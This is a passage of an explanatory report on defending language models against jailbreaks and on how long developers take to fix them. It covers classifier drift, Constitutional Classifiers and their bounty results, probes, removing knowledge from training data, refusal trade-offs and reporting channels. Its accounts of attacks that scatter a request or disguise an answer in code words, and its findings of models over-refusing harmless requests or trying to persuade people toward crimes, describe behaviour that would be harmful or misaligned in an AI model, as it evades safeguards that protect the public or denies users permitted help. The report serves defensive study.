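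This is only suggestive evidence about jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on examples is sensible when the problem is one specific jailbreak. But a developer who wants a model to resist verse, folktales and theological debate can't write examples of every style, and teaching the reasons behind a refusal may carry over better to new ones. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses a similar idea, though it did not make gpt-oss-20b resistant to verse.

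### Filters that go out of date

Even a good filter can miss more jailbreaks over time as people move on to different ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

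The researchers then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's messages itself, and the researchers added the labelled messages to its training data. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so a detector trained on one week's prompts could usually recognise the next week's. But if the detector labels a new attack as harmless, it trains on its own mistake. Self-training also gave no consistent benefit when the researchers started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month.

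Self-training may work less well than these results suggest. The researchers built about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts from only 76 distinct texts, which they sampled repeatedly according to popularity and combined with different harmful requests. A detector retrained every week would soon have seen most of those texts. The data also contains only single-turn attacks, and nobody was trying to get past this particular detector.

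Piet and colleagues found that the detector did badly on new kinds of attack. When they tested it on two automated attacks that were missing from its training data, it caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

A second system, called active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It starts with a message that has already drawn a harmful answer and separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. It then tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. This lets it recognise an attack by its effects, even if the wording is unlike anything seen before. But it can't catch a jailbreak that works for only one request, and each new jailbreak has to succeed once before the system can find it.

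Attackers can also study a defence to find its weak points. In October 2025, researchers reported that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Peng and colleagues had noted a year earlier that people had publicly broken some leading defences within hours of their release, including circuit breakers, which had looked very strong in tests against existing single-turn attacks. A defence therefore needs testing by people who know about it and have a reason to break it.

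### Protecting one subject

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had a good deal of such testing. They start from a forbidden subject rather than a list of attacks. To build them, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the company first writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what a user may and may not get help with. In an example from Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

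A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers on both sides of that line. Other steps translate them, reword them and apply known jailbreak techniques, so the training data covers many ways of asking for the same thing. The company uses this data to train two safety classifiers. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop it midway.

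Checking the model's answer helps against all four families of ordinary-language jailbreak, because a usable answer normally has to contain the dangerous details. An attacker can avoid the check only by getting the model to disguise its answer too.

To test a prototype defense, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying gradual requests, role-play, encodings and many other methods. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

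Many of the most successful reports exploited the grading. Some attackers reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through volume. Safety training alone evidently added little protection against such determined people. On a sample of prompts from the programme, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, compared with 14% for the safety-trained model and 0.5% for the safety-trained model with both classifiers.

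The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted content. In an automated test that included new kinds of attack, Claude blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

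The people who failed to break the prototype had not attacked this version, so the two results do not show that any one system was both robust and practical. The Decoder reported that Anthropic ran a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, an unofficial summary of the work, the system held for five days against 339 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages in all. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their techniques included ciphers and role-play.

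### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless text and had the model put them back together. Others told the model to answer in code words or metaphors, which the output classifier could not interpret because it did not have access to the user's message.

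These attacks can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on difficult science questions, but two methods that combined scattered requests with disguised answers cut its score, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's answer was an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. This took more compute, so the company added a lighter first check. In the final version, this check is a probe that reads Claude's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the model has already calculated. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. A false alarm from the probe usually only leads to a check by the larger classifier,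 so the company can make the probe very sensitive.

Zhao and colleagues found that a model can recognise harm without refusing, which may also help the probe. If a persuasive request leaves the model's internal signal of harm intact, a probe can use that signal to flag the request even when the model doesn't refuse.

The researchers compared four systems. A serious break here means an attack that answered at least six of eight test questions with half the detail of an unprotected model:

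| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system clearly costs less, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker because there were so few breaks. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, we would expect 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The company also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

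Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, had found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers. Zhu and colleagues' strongest automated attack also usually got past the classifiers that Anthropic had deployed. The classifiers seem to make jailbreaks much harder to find, but jailbreaks are still possible.

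### Why strict filters cover few subjects

These classifiers protect only against help with a few kinds of weapon. One reason is the number of false alarms that would come from covering everything. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

harmful conversations blocked = 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless conversations blocked = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

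The filter would block about 53 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Catching 99% of the harmful conversations would stop only four more of them, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would spare about 4,500 harmless ones. This is why such small differences in refusal rates matter.

Suppose the company adds similar filters for nine more kinds of harm. If each also wrongly flags 0.5% of conversations, and their mistakes don't overlap, the ten filters would block about 50,000 harmless conversations, or one in 20. In practice some mistakes would overlap, so the total would be lower. But Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that covering more kinds of harm leads to more refusals. Their improved classifiers added 0.38 percentage points of refusals when they covered chemical weapons, while a version covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. This is only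 a rough comparison, because the two figures measure slightly different things.

False alarms also fall unevenly across topics. If 20,000 of the million conversations were about chemistry and all 5,000 false alarms were among them, the filter would block a quarter of the chemistry conversations. A company may accept this from a filter that stops a model from helping with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it would be much harder to justify for a filter against insults.

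Some subjects also have no clear line between harmful and harmless text for a filter to learn. A marketing email and a scam can look almost identical, and so can a legal security test and a criminal one. For these harms, companies probably have to rely more on safety training, looser filters and account enforcement, so persuasion and changes of style are likely to remain more useful to an attacker there.

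### Removing the knowledge

Retraining and filters leave the model's dangerous abilities in place. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can run a downloaded copy without the developer's filters or train it further to stop refusing. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a successful jailbreak exposes less of it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it did so in two later stages of training and kept the general programming tasks.

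Moonshot then measured how often the model could write working attacks on real software flaws, with three attempts at each. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still did far better than the company's previous model, K3, which succeeded on 33.3%.

According to Maier, the model picked up the ability to hack from broad programming data, without anyone deliberately training it to. This probably explains why the cuts had only a limited effect. Someone who understands programs well enough to repair them already has much of the skill needed to attack them, and the same seems to be true of models. Removal may work better for subjects that depend on rare, specialised facts, but this test gives no evidence either way.

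Removal also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Anthropic has described a training method that might avoid this problem. It confines knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to separate modules inside a model, which a company could switch off for the public and on for approved researchers. If the control lay outside the conversation, a jailbreak could not switch a module back on, although the model might still infer some of the missing knowledge from what remained.

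## How long fixes take, and what delays them

The time to fix a jailbreak runs from its first report or publication until it no longer works on the deployed system, since a fix protects people only once it is running in the product they use. No developer seems to publish this figure regularly, and no public series appears to compare developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly companies respond. They want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model, along with the number and severity of jailbreaks.

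Companies often announce fixes without dates. All four companies in GAO's covert tests, for example, said they had since improved their safeguards, but the work could have taken a week or several months. The public evidence consists mainly of before-and-after tests, most of which don't measure how long a fix took.

### Before-and-after tests, 2023 to 2026

The earliest evidence concerns individual jailbreak prompts collected by Shen and colleagues, which mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 between its June and November 2023 versions. One of the strongest had been online for more than 240 days by then, but that figure doesn't measure how long the fix took. The fix also covered only known prompts, not role-play in general.

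In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found a quicker but partial change. They combined one role-play prompt with sensitive questions and sent them to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went only from 100% to 96%. The test again covered only one prompt. Evidently, a company can weaken a jailbreak on one of its models while it still works almost as well on another.

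The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines figures from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*) and OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6:

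| Model and kind of harm | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other kinds of harm | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026), cyberattacks | Often within hours |

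Each figure concerns one kind of harm and measures the effort of finding a jailbreak, not how long one keeps working. The rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours is a large improvement of roughly fortyfold, but the two systems may come from different companies. The 10-minute result is closer to evidence on time to fix than the seven-hour result, which came from a new attack. In the 10-minute case, the tester used a vulnerability that was already public, and it still worked on a leading model.

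Davies calls attack time a rough metric and attributes the gains more to companies' investment in safeguards than to smarter models. The institute's data support that explanation. Across models in a public attack competition, a standard measure of capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. The gap between five hours and ten minutes on the same model also suggests that companies have focused on a few subjects. For most other harms, an expert still needed only minutes to get past the safeguards in 2025.

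The 2026 results come from tests in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones, so OpenAI had probably blocked particular attacks rather than whole families of them.

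The same testing gives a rough upper limit on how long fixes take. Four private testing organisations had access to the GPT-5.6 safeguards from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before launch. The launch was presumably before 29 July, when an outside comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with rival models appeared, so each fix would have taken less than eight weeks. Few tighter limits are public. But this testing took place before release, when OpenAI had full reports from invited testers and no customers to disrupt.

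OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically. The best universal jailbreak it found let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the original safeguards on, and none after further changes. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed later in 2026, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is broader because it covers a kind of harm instead of one attack, but OpenAI chose the tests, and the figure excludes the classifiers around the model.

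### A fix that may not have lasted

In August 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, reported that leading models almost always refused to help a user commit a serious crime, but many would try to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test on newer models (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). No jailbreak was necessary, so the test measures how models handle a kind of harm, not how well they resist a particular prompt or family of attacks.

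GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it nearly every time, up from about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently fixed most of the problem in six months, though they may have started before the first results came out.

Google's decline is less clear than it looks from the headline figures, because its size, and perhaps even its direction, depends on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% at a low level of reasoning but about 25% at a high level, which is below the older model's 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every level.

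Kowal and colleagues also tested a series of Gemini Pro releases from the previous year and found that the rate rose and fell sharply with no overall trend. If a problem can return with the next release, a single time-to-fix figure is not enough, because someone also has to check that the fix still works in later releases. OpenAI describes doing this for GPT-6 Astra, with regression tests that replay jailbreaks found earlier.

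FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a more recent comparison of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but attackers could get this help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. All four were leading models tested under the same conditions in July 2026, so well-known kinds of attack were evidently still cheap on some products after competitors had made them expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol's result does not contradict the UK institute's, because the institute's experts had inside information about the safeguards.

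### Where the time goes

The work on rapid response suggests that developers can train a filter on a new jailbreak quickly. But the jailbreak keeps working until the developer has learned of it, assessed the report, and built, tested and released a fix. Suppose people share a jailbreak for 60 days before the developer learns of it. The developer then takes ten days to assess it, one to build a fix, seven to check the fix for side effects and two to release it, so the jailbreak works for 80 days. Building the fix twice as fast would save half a day, while discovering the jailbreak twice as fast would save 30 days.

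These numbers are invented, but discovery is probably the hardest step to shorten, because people who use a jailbreak to cause harm have no reason to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A developer can look for unusual conversations, search public forums and pay people to attack its models, but a jailbreak that a small group keeps secret may go unnoticed for a long time.

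Once a report arrives, the company has to reproduce the attack and decide how serious it is. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave, who runs it, says its experience has been uneven. By his account, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable for a fix on their own and do not guarantee that they will act.

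The fix must then leave ordinary users alone as far as possible. OpenAI's results on biology questions show how hard it is to keep both kinds of error low from one model to the next. They cover the models' own answers, without the classifiers around them:

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
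| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 kept nearly all of that safety gain and refused far fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5, but its wrong refusals again fell sharply. These rates come from difficult test sets and would be lower in everyday use. A company that released every fix immediately, without checking for wrong refusals, would risk an increase like GPT-5.4's each time.

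Mistakes can also happen at release. After the UK institute spent six hours finding its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. The company may well have fixed the institute's jailbreak too, but no independent tester confirmed this.

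Some models never get the fix. A developer may repair its newest model but keep offering older ones to business customers, who often build software around a particular version. The problem is worst for open-weight models because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### How speed enters an estimate of risk

Whether a fix is fast enough depends on how quickly someone could do harm with the jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The example considers a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a model's help.

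The imaginary developer collects jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, adds them to the training data, and updates both the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. This is an assumption about what a careful company might do, not a measurement of any real company's speed.

The safety case treats safeguards mainly as a cost in time. In simplified form, a novice who needs *r* useful answers must spend:

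time needed = r ÷ Q + E(r)

Here, *Q* is the number of answers the novice can put to use per day, and *E(r)* is the total time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer estimates *E(r)* by paying skilled testers to attack the system and recording how long they take. It combines these times with expert estimates of how many novices would try, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage a success would do. The risk added by the model is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it.

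Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three per day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 80. If half of all attempts last at least 20 days but only one in 20 lasts at least 80, the safeguards cut the number of novices who get all 60 answers by 90%. A published universal jailbreak removes almost all of the extra 60 days for everyone at once.

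The daily update limits this damage. In the safety case, experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. A jailbreak that lasts one day therefore gives each novice about three useful answers, while one that lasts a month gives about 90, more than the 60 in the example.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a worst case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards and the daily updates fail to stop it. With the example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attempts at misuse take weeks or months to succeed. The safety case still holds because the developer's policy is to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of noticing the problem, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

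However, the month starts when the developer notices the jailbreak. In this simulation, a developer that needs the full month to respond has about two months to notice. The strongest prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection were online for longer than that, although the models of 2023 were much less capable of helping with large-scale harm.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary. The three-month figure would change with different guesses about how long novices persist or how much the chat model helps them. They also acknowledge that the argument does not work for harm that needs only a few answers or a few days. Even a patch within 24 hours would not stop a user who wants a convincing scam message tonight. The approach is useful mainly because a company can use it to try to work out how fast its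 fixes must be for each kind of harm.

### Why reports do not always reach the developer

A daily update also depends on people being able to report the jailbreaks they find. Gleave and Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, describe these obstacles: many companies have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, existing reporting programmes usually require broad secrecy agreements, and developers grade the severity of reports themselves.

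By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete channels for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a secrecy agreement before they can submit. Some bounties are open for only a month or two and cover a single product. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes, which deal with more traditional flaws, such as access to another user's account.

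Independent researchers also face a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. A researcher who doesn't join a bounty program can try to contact someone on the right team, which takes connections, or publish the jailbreak, which helps attackers.

Barton-Cooper's own report to xAI is the clearest example of one that failed. The company's bounty programme directs reports about model behaviour to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to it about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. The only reply was automatic. This is one report to one company, and xAI might have fixed the problem without answering, but neither Barton-Cooper nor anyone trying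 to measure how long fixes take had a way to find out.

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its programme, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Both positions are partly right. The rapid-response experiments support the reply for variants of a known attack, but not for new methods. Mismatched generalization and competing objectives probably need long-term work, but that isn't a good reason to refuse reports in the meantime, because a company can block a known attack this week while spending years on the underlying weakness.

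Google's product tools are also poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track what happened next. A separate form for legal complaints carries a notice that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Both tools deal with individual answers, so a user cannot explain the method that produced them, which Google would need to know to fix the problem.

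### Secrecy and severity

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company fixes it, anyone can use it. OpenAI omits details that could help attackers from its public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards, and it has shared its scenarios for new biological threats only with selected outsiders.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers private, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreement keeps all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. In traditional computer security, a researcher typically keeps a flaw private for a few months while the company repairs it, and then publishes.

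A jailbreak may stay dangerous for longer after a fix than a software flaw does, because a reworded version may still work and the same method may work on another company's model. This is a reason to keep the exact prompt secret even after a fix. It does not apply to the dates of the report and the fix or a general description of the method, which are all that a record of time to fix would need.

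Secrecy can also delay fixes at other developers. Current agreements leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer may tell another whose model has the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for them to share such information. The public cannot see how much they use the arrangement.

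Developers also decide how serious each report is, often using criteria they do not publish. They have an incentive to underrate reports, since a universal jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises its resistance to attack. A low rating can also delay the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both have submitted findings to these companies, so they are not neutral, but published criteria would let outsiders check disputed ratings.

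Companies may also ignore reports out of fear of being sued. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism, so companies do think about liability. But this is weak evidence that fear of lawsuits explains any particular failure to reply, because a company with too few staff to handle reports would look the same from outside.

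### Claude Fable 5 and outside pressure

In 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the suspension to an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks and to concern about the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic later redeployed the model.

Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, and anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic also published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

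These changes remove several of the obstacles that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, but only for one subject. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still requires applicants to be accepted and to sign a secrecy agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. The open programme came after the government stepped in, which fits that conclusion.

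Pressure is probably only part of the explanation. Security researchers have long-established practices for reporting and publishing software flaws, which made an open programme easier to set up. A leaked answer about a biological weapon may also be harder to contain than a software flaw, which a company can repair. Still, Anthropic created a channel without a secrecy agreement soon after it had a strong reason to, which makes it harder to argue that such channels are impractical.

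Suspending access is also the fastest way to stop a jailbreak, because nobody has to understand the attack first. Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer this option as a last resort. But suspending access also cuts off every legitimate user, so a government or company can hardly do it for each new jailbreak.

### An independent route for reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports all year, grade them against a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Researchers could publish after the companies had a limited time to make repairs. They base this proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In a September 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also looked at how far such practices carry over to AI safeguards.

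In July 2026, a team from six US universities, including Stanford and MIT, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI. It sends reports about AI systems directly into the center's existing process. A researcher with a jailbreak that affects several models would no longer need a contact at each company. If the center applied its usual practice to these reports, its records could also provide the dates needed to track publicly how long fixes take.

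The tool is at an early stage and cannot make a developer fix anything. A company that sends researchers only automatic replies could do the same with these reports. The main difference is that the center's process does not let one company keep a finding secret indefinitely, so a company that ignored a report would run a greater risk of embarrassment.
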